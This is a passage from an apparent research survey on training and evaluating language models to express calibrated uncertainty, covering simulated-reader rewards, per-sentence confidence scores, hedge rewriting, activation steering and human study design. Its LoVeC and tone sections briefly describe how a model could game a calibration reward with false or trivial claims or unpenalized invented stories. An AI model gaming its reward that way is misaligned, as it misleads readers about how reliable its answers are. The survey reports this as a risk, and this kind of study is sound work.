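The main baseline is a copy of Llama 2 7B that the researchers trained with reinforcement learning to write paragraphs containing the right answer, without stating its confidence. They tested all the models on new TriviaQA questions and, without further training, on *Jeopardy!* questions, school and college science (SciQ), expert-written biomedical questions (BioASQ) and biographies of 500 people. Each cell gives accuracy, then the reader's ECE:

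| Test | Factuality training | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, simulated reader | 63.3% / 0.37 | 61.0% / 0.17 | 64.7% / 0.11 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6% / 0.40 | 57.4% / 0.16 | 60.1% / 0.12 |
| *Jeopardy!* | 64.1% / 0.36 | 62.5% / 0.16 | 65.7% / 0.09 |
| SciQ | 56.1% / 0.44 | 54.9% / 0.31 | 56.9% / 0.21 |
| BioASQ | 38.0% / 0.62 | 38.5% / 0.39 | 38.9% / 0.34 |
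| Biographies, claim by claim | 39.9% / 0.60 | 44.5% / 0.30 | 46.8% / 0.27 |

The full method cut calibration error on every test without reducing accuracy. GPT-4, a much stronger model at the time, answered 78% of the TriviaQA questions correctly when the researchers asked it to include probabilities, but readers' forecasts based on its answers had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.21.

The gap between the full method and factuality training is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers assigned 100% confidence to every paragraph from a model whose output includes no confidence levels, so the baseline's ECE equals its error rate. Real readers might be less confident. If they assigned 85% to every TriviaQA answer that came without a confidence level, the baseline's ECE would be 0.22 instead of 0.37, still twice that of the full method.

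The first stage accounts for most of the improvement on every test. Reinforcement learning lowered ECE most on SciQ, from 0.31 to 0.21, and least on BioASQ and the biographies. On BioASQ, ECE fell only from 0.39 to 0.34. If nearly all the remaining error is overconfidence, readers would be about 73% sure of answers that are right 39% of the time.

Only the biographies test confidence throughout a text. Claude split each one into claims, checked them against Wikipedia, and converted verbal hedges into probabilities using a table from a 1990 study, in which "possible" means 30% and "likely" 75%. The ECE was 0.27, far better than the baseline's 0.60, but most of the gain again came from the first stage. This is consistent with a reward that scores one question per paragraph.

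Accuracy on the biographies rose partly because the claims became vaguer, which made them easier to get right but less informative. Band and colleagues offer this explanation for why even the first stage beat factuality training, a result that surprised them. For example, the factuality-trained model's biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne gives specific years for his moves between teams, while the calibrated model's biography mostly lists teams he may have worked for.

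The researchers do not report AUROC, so it is hard to say exactly how well readers could separate right answers from wrong ones. But their plots show that the forecasts cover a wide range and that accuracy rises as the forecasts do.

### The human readers

The human evaluation covered 1,008 TriviaQA questions, each with paragraphs from three models, so it was far larger than LACIE's test with people. The full method had an ECE of 0.12 in this evaluation, close to the 0.11 it had in simulation.

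But the annotators differed from ordinary readers. The researchers told them to interpret the paragraphs literally and ignore what they already knew. The annotators saw the correct answer with each paragraph, because they also had to mark whether the paragraph's top answer was right. The researchers selected 15 of 117 people through tests with unambiguous examples, then dropped five and discarded their labels because their judgements no longer agreed well with Claude's.

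The test therefore shows that careful people can extract roughly the same probabilities as the simulated reader, but not what people believe after reading such a paragraph for their own purposes. For the baseline's unhedged paragraphs, ECE was almost exactly the error rate, which means that annotators gave nearly all of them 100%. They had little choice, because they had been told to read literally.

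Even these annotators differed from Claude on individual paragraphs. For the full method, their confidence ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with Claude's, compared with 0.89 between annotators on the 5% of examples used to check agreement. Because ECE averages over many answers, two readers can have almost the same ECE and still disagree about which answers to believe.

### Forecasts or decisions

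A forecast shows how strongly the reader believes an answer, whereas LACIE uses only a decision to accept or reject it. If the reader's belief in the true answer rises from 70% to 95%, the reward rises from −0.36 to −0.05. If the reader instead puts 95% on a wrong answer, at most 5% is left for the right one.

A forecast also leaves the costs to the reader, so a quiz player and a journalist can apply different thresholds to the same text.

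However, this method depends more on its simulated reader following instructions. The forecaster divides probability among the answers, so it has to see them, and developers can't redact them as LACIE does. Only an instruction stops the forecaster from using its own knowledge, and a similar instruction proved unreliable in LACIE's experiments. The risk is smaller when a paragraph states percentages that the reader can copy, but a reader that recognizes *Treasure Island* as correct might still raise its forecast for that answer, which would give the model more reward than its wording deserved.

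The simulated reader must also infer probabilities from text as people do. In one paragraph about which proteins a cell-growth pathway requires, the trained model gives the right answer, Rag GTPases, a 10% chance. In the next sentence, it writes that amino acids activate the pathway by binding to Rag GTPases. A literal reader would forecast 10%, but a biologist who noticed the contradiction might forecast a much higher probability.

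### Whether tone can affect the reward

The simulated reader sees the whole paragraph, so implicit markers can in principle affect this reward. They probably have little effect in practice, because the first stage fills the paragraphs with explicit statements, and Band and colleagues note that those relevant to the question are usually numerical. Claude, whose forecasts the smaller readers imitate, would then mostly copy the stated numbers.

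If the model added the invented cinema story to a stated 60%, a literal reader would still forecast 60%. A real person might forecast 80% after reading the story, but the reward wouldn't reflect the extra 20 points, so training wouldn't discourage the model from including the story.

Developers could test whether the simulated reader responds to length, detail and tone as people do by varying these features in a paragraph, keeping its percentages fixed, and comparing how far the two sets of forecasts move. If only people's forecasts move, the training will not account for the effect of those features.

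### A score for each sentence

More recent work mostly attaches numbers to parts of a text, which avoids the need to simulate a reader. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, train a model to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. A fact-checking model compares each sentence with retrieved evidence and gives it a factuality score on the same scale. With both scores converted to the range from 0 to 1, the reward for a sentence rises with

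f ln c + (1 − f) ln(1 − c)

where f is its factuality and c the stated confidence. It is highest when c equals f.

The researchers trained one version with reinforcement learning and another with DPO. Each DPO pair contains the same sentences twice, once with the fact-checker's scores and once with random wrong ones, so the model learns to change its scores rather than its claims.

Under reinforcement learning, the model could game the reward by writing false sentences and scoring them 0, or by writing only obvious truths and scoring them 10. Tan and colleagues include the method among those that put calibration ahead of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues add rewards for informative, well-formatted text and report that length and factual accuracy held steady.

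They trained on WildHallucinations, a set of topics from real chatbot conversations. They tested on new topics from the same set, on biographies, and on PopQA, which covers people, cities, films and companies. For Llama-3-8B, the table lists a version of ECE for graded correctness, then the rank correlation between confidence and factuality. LUQ is an earlier method that samples several responses and measures how well they agree.

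| | WildHallucinations | Biographies | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 0.06 / 0.09 | 0.24 / 0.01 | 0.24 / 0.05 |
| LUQ | 0.22 / 0.57 | 0.30 / 0.64 | 0.23 / 0.63 |
| LoVeC, supervised only | 0.15 / 0.59 | 0.26 / 0.59 | 0.28 / 0.53 |
| LoVeC, reinforcement learning | 0.08 / 0.63 | 0.11 / 0.69 | 0.05 / 0.63 |
| LoVeC, DPO | 0.05 / 0.62 | 0.06 / 0.67 | 0.04 / 0.63 |

Prompting alone produces scores that look well calibrated on WildHallucinations but barely distinguish true sentences from false ones. LUQ ranks sentences nearly as well as LoVeC, but its scores are far off on average. Since LUQ uses no labelled examples, fitting its scores to some known answers would probably close part of the gap in ECE. LoVeC has a clearer advantage in speed. It took about a twentieth of the time because it scores sentences as it writes them. The two methods also seem to pick up different information,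 since combining them raised the rank correlation by about 5 points.

Zhang and colleagues found that the logarithmic reward worked better than one based on the squared difference, and they attribute this partly to the logarithmic score being a proper scoring rule. The squared difference is also proper, so a more likely reason is that the logarithmic score penalizes confident errors more harshly.

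Readers can misinterpret a LoVeC score because the fact-checker gives partial credit. A 7 out of 10 may describe a sentence that is mostly right but has a wrong date, yet a reader could easily take it as a 70% chance that the whole sentence is true. The sentence's wording also doesn't have to change with the score, so a false claim can still sound assured with a 2 beside it. Zhang and colleagues compared the scores with fact-checks, not with what people believed after reading. They also left Band and colleagues' method out of their comparison, arguing that verbal expressions of doubt don't suit automated measurement, so it is unclear which of the two methods serves readers better.

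### A score for each claim

Scoring individual claims avoids the ambiguity of partly true sentences but normally requires someone to label every claim. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a combined score for the whole response, either the product or the minimum of its claim scores. For claims scored at 90%, 80% and 70%, the product is about 50% and the minimum is 70%. The product is the chance that every claim is right if their errors are independent. The minimum suits reasoning that is only as good as its weakest step, but it doesn't reflect how small doubts add up. With either method, a single verdict on the response doesn't show which claim was wrong.

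*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) has the model list its claims with a confidence for each, trains the model to match those confidences to whether the claims are correct, and then trains it to be more factual. The model can then leave out claims it is unsure of. On biographies, the method improved the accuracy of claims by up to 39.9% over competing methods, and the paper reports that the model still recalled as many facts. Readers see fewer mistakes but miss the uncertain possibilities the model left out, which Band and colleagues' graded statements would have kept.

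## How to correct the wording without retraining the model

A developer who builds on someone else's model can often only change the prompt or have a second model reword the finished answer. A developer with access to the weights can also adjust the model's activations while it writes. Steyvers and colleagues showed that rewording alone can change what readers believe. Knowing which answers to hedge, and by how much, is the difficult part.

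### Asking for hedges

The simplest option is to tell the model to express any uncertainty it has. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 16 models and ten datasets. It compared how decisive each claim sounded with the model's internal confidence in it, estimated from 20 further responses to the same question. The final score gives every level of internal confidence equal weight. A model that always sounds certain therefore gets about 0.5, because its score on each claim equals its internal confidence, and the levels from 0 to 1 average 0.5.

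Without any instruction, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 and often didn't hedge at all. Even when each dataset was paired with the best of four requests to express uncertainty, the averages reached only 0.50 to 0.62. The wording of the request hardly mattered.

Longer system prompts did better. The researchers had GPT-4o and Claude write prompts that described the assistant as very good at judging its own certainty and gave examples of hedges. To see which part helped, they also tested prompts with the examples alone. These are the scores on PopQA, with the prompts that GPT-4o wrote:

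| | Simple request | Examples of hedges | Examples and self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The examples alone produced nearly half the gain for Gemini and two thirds or more for the other models, although Liu, Yona and colleagues call the self-assessment part crucial.

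Uninformative wording can do well on this score, as it can on other faithfulness scores. A model that sounded 50% sure of every claim would get 0.75, as high as anything in the table. The main results for the longer prompts give only this score and accuracy, so they don't show whether the model hedged the claims it was least sure of. Annotators preferred the new responses to those from a simple request 83% of the time, but that doesn't show which claims were hedged either.

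Prompts designed to improve accuracy can reduce faithfulness. With one existing prompt, the model lists facts and reflects on them before giving its confidence. This prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's faithfulness score on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.21.

### Rewriting a finished answer

Yeh and colleagues propose Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration (RALC), which chooses the hedges in an answer instead of leaving that choice to the model that answered. It estimates how sure the answer sounds, corrects that estimate using past results, looks up hedges that convey the corrected confidence, and has a model rewrite the answer with them.

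Three small models, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, stand in for readers. Each rates the answer's apparent confidence three times, and a Beta distribution summarizes the nine ratings. If m is their mean and v their variance, then:

α + β = m(1 − m)/v − 1

Suppose the answer is "It was *Batman Returns*", and readers' ratings have a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 0.0082, which is a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The total α + β is then about 10. Multiplying it by the mean gives α = 9, which leaves β = 1, so the distribution is Beta(9, 1). The total would be smaller if readers agreed less.

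Platt scaling then corrects the mean. It fits an S-shaped curve, based on the same function σ as the Bradley–Terry model, to earlier answers that a grader has marked right or wrong:

corrected mean = σ(w × ln[m/(1 − m)] + b)

A value of w below 1 pulls confidence towards 50%, and a negative b lowers it at every level. With w = 0.5 and b = −0.5, the calculation for *Batman Returns* is 0.5 × 2.20 − 0.5 = 0.60, and σ(0.60) is about 0.65. The two Beta parameters still add up to 10, because past results show how often such answers were right but not how closely readers should agree. The target is therefore roughly Beta(6.5, 3.5).

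RALC finds a matching hedge in a lexicon that the researchers built in advance. For each hedge, a model wrote 20 sentences from uncheckable statements such as "The neighbour is home", and the same three raters scored each sentence three times. Each hedge therefore has its own Beta distribution, based on up to 180 ratings. RALC shortlists the 30 hedges whose means are closest to the target's, then picks the five whose whole distributions are closest to it.

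Comparing whole distributions matters when two hedges have the same average reading. Suppose, with invented figures, that the lexicon lists "probably" as Beta(7, 4) and "I'd guess" as Beta(1.3, 0.7). Both average about 65%, but readers disagree much more about "I'd guess", so "probably" fits better. The rewriting model receives the original answer and the five hedges:

- Before: "It was *Batman Returns*."
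- After: "It was probably *Batman Returns*."

The rewritten answer still gives the wrong film because the rewriting model is told to preserve the meaning and change only the tone. Under the same instruction, it could also keep an invented story about seeing the film in its opening week.

Platt scaling also can't separate answers that sounded equally confident. If right and wrong answers both read as 90% sure, it moves them all to 65%. RALC can avoid this by starting from a different signal, such as agreement among 20 sampled responses. If 13 responses name the same film and seven don't, the starting distribution is Beta(13, 7). But the total of 20 counts samples, not readers, so there is little reason to look for a hedge whose readers agree to the same degree.

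Measuring agreement among samples requires only text, which is all that many commercial models provide. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares 24 ways to estimate confidence from text alone. No method was best in every case, but combining several signals usually worked well, and so did comparing candidate answers.

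### Surprise at the truth

Despite its name, the Faithfulness Divergence that Yeh and colleagues introduce measures readers' surprise at learning whether an answer was right, not agreement with internal confidence. The calculation adds 1 to α if the answer is right, or 1 to β if it is wrong, and compares the new distribution with the old one:

divergence = (α + β) × KL(new ‖ old)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution departs from the old. Multiplying by α + β makes an error count for more when readers shared the mistaken belief. For the two versions of the *Batman Returns* answer, the formula gives:

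| | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before, Beta(9, 1) | 0.05 | 3.74 |
| After, Beta(6.5, 3.5) | 0.26 | 0.87 |

If 65% of such answers are right, the rewrite cuts the average from 1.34 to 0.47.

However, the measure favours more caution than accuracy justifies. For answers that are right 90% of the time, with α + β still at 10, wording that readers take as 90% has an average divergence of 0.42, while wording they take as 75% has 0.28. The paper acknowledges that the measure is not a proper scoring rule and recommends reading it alongside calibration. A fall in divergence could mean only that the answers contain more hedges.

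### Results on five models

The researchers tested RALC on five open models, the largest with 31 billion parameters. The questions came from MMLU, TruthfulQA and SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark. They fitted the Platt scaling on the first 30% of each dataset and tested on the rest. The table gives averages over the five models, with "ratings" and "agreement" as the starting signals. ECE here is adapted to distributions.

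| | MMLU | SQuAD 2.0 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in ECE, ratings | 38.1% | 43.4% | 39.6% |
| Fall in ECE, agreement | 49.8% | 58.7% | 45.0% |
| Fall in divergence, ratings | 11.4% | 62.0% | 60.5% |
| Fall in divergence, agreement | 21.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| AUROC, original answers | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| AUROC, prompting for hedges | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| AUROC after RALC, ratings | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
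| AUROC after RALC, agreement | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

RALC's largest improvements, 66% in divergence and 58% in ECE, both came from using the agreement signal. When it used ratings instead, RALC made the wording less overconfident but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, as expected, since the correction treats similar-sounding answers alike. A developer who wants readers to know which answers to doubt therefore needs the extra samples that the agreement signal requires, and even with them AUROC stayed below 0.67.

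Prompting the model to hedge usually improved calibration much less than RALC did. On TruthfulQA, prompting lowered Llama-3.1-8B's ECE from 0.43 to 0.39, while RALC with the agreement signal lowered it to 0.25.

Rewriting made some results worse. GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest divergence of the five models on MMLU, at 0.58, and rewriting raised it to 1.12 with ratings and 1.33 with token probabilities. The divergence figures for the agreement signal may also be unreliable, because the paper's model-by-model results imply an average fall on MMLU of about 40%, almost twice the 21.6% in its summary.

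Yeh and colleagues then applied scaling fitted on one dataset to the other two. Average ECE and divergence improved for every pair of datasets. With the agreement signal, ECE fell by 30% to 62%, and scaling fitted on another dataset sometimes worked better than scaling fitted on the dataset itself. They attribute this to overconfident answers in all three datasets, since scaling fitted where overconfidence was severe could lower confidence more than scaling fitted where it was mild. The same correction would make calibration worse on a subject where the model was underconfident, but none of the three datasets tested that.

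The transfer figures for MMLU are hard to compare because the ECE before rewriting differs between them, though it shouldn't depend on where the scaling was fitted. Dividing each reported fall in ECE by its percentage gives a starting ECE of about 0.21 for scaling fitted on MMLU itself and 0.33 for scaling fitted on TruthfulQA.

### When the same models write the dictionary and mark the test

The same three raters score the original answers, supply the ratings in the lexicon, and score the rewritten answers. If they rate "probably" as 65% for the lexicon, they will tend to rate it as 65% in the test. The paper reports a rank correlation above 0.9 between the raters' scores for the rewritten answers and the target confidence. This shows that the rewriting model used the hedges consistently, but people could still take "probably" to mean 80%. The lexicon and the test would then share the same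 15-point error, and the results would look just as good.

The process uses human ratings only in the raters' prompt, which includes examples from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* of how people interpreted various hedges. The researchers checked the raters against that paper's benchmark and found a rank correlation of 0.85. This test is easier than one on fresh human ratings because the prompt already contained information from the same source. A rank correlation also can't detect a constant error such as those 15 points.

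The prompt instructs the raters to score unhedged answers towards 100. That fits how people treated plain statements in the Marvin experiments, but it means the original answers scored high partly because of this instruction.

This circularity doesn't affect the correctness scores, because a grading model judged the answers against reference answers. The higher AUROC with the agreement signal therefore shows that the new hedges carry information about which answers are right. No people read the rewritten answers, so it is untested whether readers would infer the intended degree of belief from the hedges.

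### Adjusting the activations

A developer with access to the weights can change how sure a model sounds as it writes. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the researchers collected questions that a model answered with heavy hedging and others that it answered flatly. They averaged the model's activations over each set, at the last token of the question, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in activation space. Adding this direction to the activations made the model's answers sound less sure, and subtracting it made them sound surer. A direction found on one trivia dataset also worked on two others.

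For each question, the researchers measure how much the meanings of sampled answers vary and how much doubt the wording expresses, both on a scale from 0 to 1. They subtract the second score from the first and add the direction with that strength, up to a cap. Scores of 0.8 and 0.1, for example, give a strength of 0.7 unless the cap is lower. If the wording already expresses more doubt than the samples warrant, the strength is zero, so the method doesn't correct answers that hedge too much.

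The table gives averages over three datasets of short factual questions. A confident mistake is a wrong answer that a judge model rated as sounding sure.

| | Confident mistakes | Refusals | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 19.1% → 27.9% | 48.5% → 46.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 7.8% → 21.2% | 45.3% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 16.2% → 22.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% |
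| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 6.1% → 10.1% | 64.1% → 62.9% |

Confident mistakes fell by about 30% on average. Much of the improvement came from refusals, although Ji and colleagues aim for nuanced wording instead. For Llama-3.1-8B, confident mistakes fell by 10.1 points. Wrong answers of any kind fell by 6.7 points, and the other 3.4 points were mistakes that the model still made but now hedged. The proportions were similar for Mistral-7B, but for the other two models more than half of the drop came from hedging.

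The researchers also replaced the direction with random vectors of the same size. On TriviaQA, random vectors reduced Llama-3.1-8B's confident mistakes from 23.3% to 20.1%, and the real direction reduced them to 19.0%, so most of that gain didn't depend on the direction. The direction mattered much more on a set of real search queries, where random vectors reduced confident mistakes from 40.2% to 35.2% and the real direction reduced them to 26.2%.

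*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) applies a similar method to stated percentages. Miao and Ungar looked for one direction in the model's activations that predicted how often it would be right and another that predicted the confidence it would state. In the model they analysed most closely, the two directions were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 would mean identical directions and 0 unrelated ones). A probe can therefore read the model's likely accuracy from its activations even when its stated percentage doesn't reflect that accuracy.

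The correction takes the probe's estimate as a target and shifts the activations just enough to make the model state that estimate. On a set of maths problems, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral-7B, from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5-7B.

These figures come from asking the model to rate its chance of solving a problem it has not attempted, then averaging 50 such ratings to get the final confidence. The researchers separated rating from solving because steering the stated confidence while the model solved the problem lowered its accuracy. The percentage therefore applies to the problem as a whole, so a right and a wrong solution to it would get the same number.

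Both papers relied mostly on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. But Kumaran's steering changed how often the larger Gemma 4 31B withheld an answer. This suggests that in larger models too, an adjustment meant to soften the wording could also change whether the reader gets an answer.

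## How to check the result with real readers

Most of the methods described so far used simulated readers for training, and many of their tests used them too. Simulation is cheap and fast, but the results apply to people only if people react to hedges, numbers and tone as the simulated reader does. A developer can check how closely simulated and real readers' reactions match before recruiting a full set of participants.

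### How models read hedges

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models for the probability conveyed by each of eleven phrases, from "impossible" to "certain". Each model answered ten times per phrase, and the researchers compared the averages with a 1990 synthesis of 20 studies of people. The models put the phrases in the same order as people and matched them closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They tended to give the other phrases higher probabilities than people do. The biggest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among models and 37% among people.

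Pairs of opposite words suggest how much the models' readings usually differ from people's. People's average readings of "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85% and the models' to about 96%, so the models read the two words roughly 5 points higher on average. For "very likely" and "very unlikely", the difference is only 1 or 2 points. A speaker trained against such a listener would learn to say "unlikely" for chances slightly higher than people take the word to mean, so people would underestimate those chances.

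Some of the 19 models are very unreliable, which the average doesn't show. In a second test, the researchers gave each model a number, had it choose a matching phrase, and then asked it in a separate query what number that phrase meant. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original number by 4.5 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6. Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B missed by 27 and 28 points, which is worse than the average miss of 25 points from answering 50% every time.

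Small Mistral and Llama models also served as LACIE's listeners and as the raters in RALC, the rewriting method. The result doesn't apply directly to them, because LACIE's listener only accepted or rejected answers, and the prompt for RALC's raters included examples of human readings. But it is a good reason to run this kind of check on the exact model and prompt that will stand in for the reader.

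Averages can also hide misunderstandings. When Petridis and colleagues asked for an explanation with each number, most models became more consistent. But GPT-5.4-nano once reversed the scale and rated "impossible" at 90%, and GPT-OSS-20B sometimes estimated how likely anyone was to type the prompt. Reading a few dozen raw responses would catch such errors.

These tests presented the phrases on their own, while *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* attached them to statements. According to a summary by Petridis and colleagues, models gave the same phrase a higher probability when they believed the statement, and this bias was much larger than in people. Hiding the answer, as LACIE does, keeps that bias out of the listener's decision.

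Running one model a hundred times is also a poor substitute for asking a hundred readers, because it won't reproduce their disagreement. In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave less varied answers than people did when the phrases appeared in sentences about a man or a woman. For some phrases, including "highly unlikely", a model gave the same value every time.

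*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger mismatch, with "very likely" at 0.355 for GPT-4o and 0.853 for people, but the two figures measure different things. The human figure is the average probability people took the phrase to mean. For GPT-4o, the researchers chose the value for each phrase that best predicted whether answers containing it were right, so the figure describes how the model uses "very likely", not how it interprets the phrase.

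Even as a measure of use, 0.355 probably isn't a probability. The values the paper lists for GPT-4o run from exactly 0 (for "likely") to exactly 1 (for "absolutely certain"), and all are multiples of 1/31. This suggests the researchers stretched a narrower set of scores to fill the whole range.

Duan and colleagues also report a result closer to what readers would experience. They scored GPT-4o's hedges on school maths problems using the average human readings, and got an AUROC of 0.41. Someone who relied on the hedges to tell right answers from wrong ones would have done worse than guessing, because the right answers tended to sound slightly less sure. Refitting the phrases to the model's own record raised the AUROC to about 0.6.

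*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trains models with hedges matched to their level of confidence, using a meta-analysis of how people interpret common expressions. The matches reflect each hedge's average meaning, so a particular audience may still read it differently.

### Can a model stand in for the reader?

Many studies use a model to judge how assertive a text sounds. The model that Gani and colleagues used agreed closely with human ratings of short texts, with a rank correlation of 0.87. But the scored examples in its prompt came from studies of people, which made it easier for the model to match human ratings.

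Readers can also find a text assertive without believing it. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, the readers who spotted invented details could have rated that reasoning as very assertive and still rejected it. Ratings from a judge of assertiveness can show that training changed the wording, but not how the change affected readers' beliefs.

The choice of raters affects the comparison too. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) used 129 raters in the United States, who compared pairs of texts that made the same claim and chose the one that sounded more confident. To qualify, they had to pick the majority's choice in at least four of five trial examples. This removes careless participants but also some people who read confidence in an unusual way, so the remaining raters will probably agree with each other more often than members of the public would.

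A model that judges wording well will not necessarily write well. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) compared these abilities in 14 models. In one task, a model had to judge whether a conclusion followed from some statements, and separately fill in a missing word so that the conclusion followed. GPT-4o filled in the word correctly in 92% of the problems it had judged correctly and 14% of those it had misjudged. Mistral-7B showed the opposite pattern, filling in the word correctly in 24% of the problems it had judged correctly and 79% of those it had misjudged.

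In another task, models chose between words such as "a" and "the" to suit a story. Many were better at judging the choice than making it, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose correctly and made more mistakes when judging. None of the tasks involved confidence, so the gaps may be a different size for hedging. Still, the results show that a developer has to test the speaker and the listener separately, even when the same model plays both roles.

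*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) sets out a more direct test of simulated readers. Models play users who either rely on an incomplete answer or look it up, as people did in the Marvin game, and the researchers compare the models' choices with the published rates for people. They also swap the order of the two options, because a model may favour whichever comes first. The paper cites evidence that simulated users misjudge how often real people succeed at a task, and that the results depend on which model plays the user.

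A developer could use the same design with a few hundred human decisions about the model's own answers. The simulated reader should match both people's overall acceptance rate and the change in that rate when an answer includes a hedge. A simulated reader that matches the overall rate but ignores hedges would be useless for training.

### A test with people

The participants should not already know the answers. Asking them to answer each question first would commit them to a guess, so it is better to test the questions on a separate group and keep the ones that few people can answer. Participants can report afterwards if they knew an answer, and researchers can leave those cases out of the analysis.

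The researchers also need to know what share of the answers is wrong. Using equal numbers of right and wrong answers gives as much evidence about one kind as the other, but most models in use are right more than half the time. Suppose readers accept 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. If half of all the answers are wrong, 43% of the accepted ones will be wrong, compared with under 8% if one in ten is wrong.

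The test report should state separately how often readers accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones, so that anyone can recalculate the outcome for a model with a different accuracy. This calculation assumes that readers don't change their behaviour when errors become rare. Giving one group of readers a realistic share of errors would test that assumption.

One group of readers can see answers from the trained model and another can see answers from the untrained one. A useful third group would read answers with as many hedges as the trained model uses, but placed at random. If the random hedges help readers as much as the trained model's do, training has only made readers more cautious. If training changed the answers as well as the wording, a further comparison should keep each answer fixed and vary only how confident it sounds.

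Readers should accept or reject each answer and also state the probability that it is correct. Their decisions apply to only one balance between the harm of accepting a wrong answer and the harm of rejecting a right one, while their probabilities can be used to calculate the readers' own ECE and AUROC. The probabilities also show changes in belief that don't alter the decision, such as a fall from 95% to 70%.

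Paying by a proper scoring rule gives readers a reason to report what they believe. With the Brier score, a reader might receive

payment = 10 cents × [1 − (outcome − stated probability)²]

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who thinks an answer has a 70% chance of being right expects 7.9 cents by saying 70% and 7 cents by saying 100%. The incentive is weak close to the truth, since saying 80% still earns 7.8 cents on average. It therefore helps to tell participants plainly that honest estimates pay best.

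It also matters whether participants learn the right answer after each question. A test without feedback is closer to ordinary chatbot use, and a separate group that gets feedback can show how quickly readers adapt to a speaker's hedges.

The test should include native speakers of every language in which the model will be used. It would be risky to translate the English hedges and assume they have the same effect, because Japanese readers in the study by Rathi and colleagues discounted hedges that worked in English.

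### How many readers it takes

In LACIE's test, people accepted 76% of the untrained model's wrong answers. Suppose a developer wants to be able to detect a fall to 60%. The number of judgments needed from each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real:

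n = 2.80² × (0.1824 + 0.2400) / 0.0256 ≈ 130

Each group therefore has to make about 130 judgments of wrong answers. If half the answers are wrong, that means 260 answers in all.

The formula assumes that the judgments are independent, but a trusting reader will tend to accept one answer after another. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how similar one person's judgments are to each other. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, a study of how to display a model's uncertainty, assumed an ICC of 0.20 when planning their sample. If each reader judges m wrong answers, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ICC:

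| Wrong answers per reader | Factor | Judgments per group | Readers per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 130 | 130 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 208 | 52 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 364 | 37 |
| 25 | 5.8 | 754 | 31 |

With this ICC, each group needs more than 26 readers, no matter how many answers each person judges. If the same people judge both models, their personal habits partly cancel out, so fewer readers may be enough. The test also needs many questions and an analysis that allows for differences between them, because some wrong answers fool almost everyone.

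Showing that people still accept right answers takes a much bigger test than showing that they accept fewer wrong ones. Suppose the true acceptance rate for right answers is 84% with both models, and the developer wants to rule out a fall of 5 percentage points or more. With a one-sided 5% test and 80% power, each group has to make about 665 independent judgments of right answers. A test large enough to show fewer false acceptances can easily miss a fall in the acceptance of right answers.

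### Showing uncertainty in the interface

A chatbot can also display its uncertainty next to the answer without changing the answer's wording. Villavicencio and colleagues tested three such displays on 192 people in the United States, split into four groups of 48. Three groups each saw a different display, and the fourth saw none. Everyone answered the same eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of fixed responses from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. They could follow links in the response or search the web before deciding.

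One group saw the less certain words, judged by token probabilities, highlighted in red. Another saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the main claim, each with a percentage. The last group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole response. The table shows how often people's final answers agreed with the model's, and how confident they were in those answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Agreement, model right | Agreement, model wrong | Confidence in own answer |
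|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 82.7% | 51.7% | 4.25 |
| Words highlighted | 88.6% | 57.3% | 4.16 |
| Argument diagram | 82.0% | 51.9% | 3.96 |
| Score for whole response | 76.6% | 55.1% | 4.09 |

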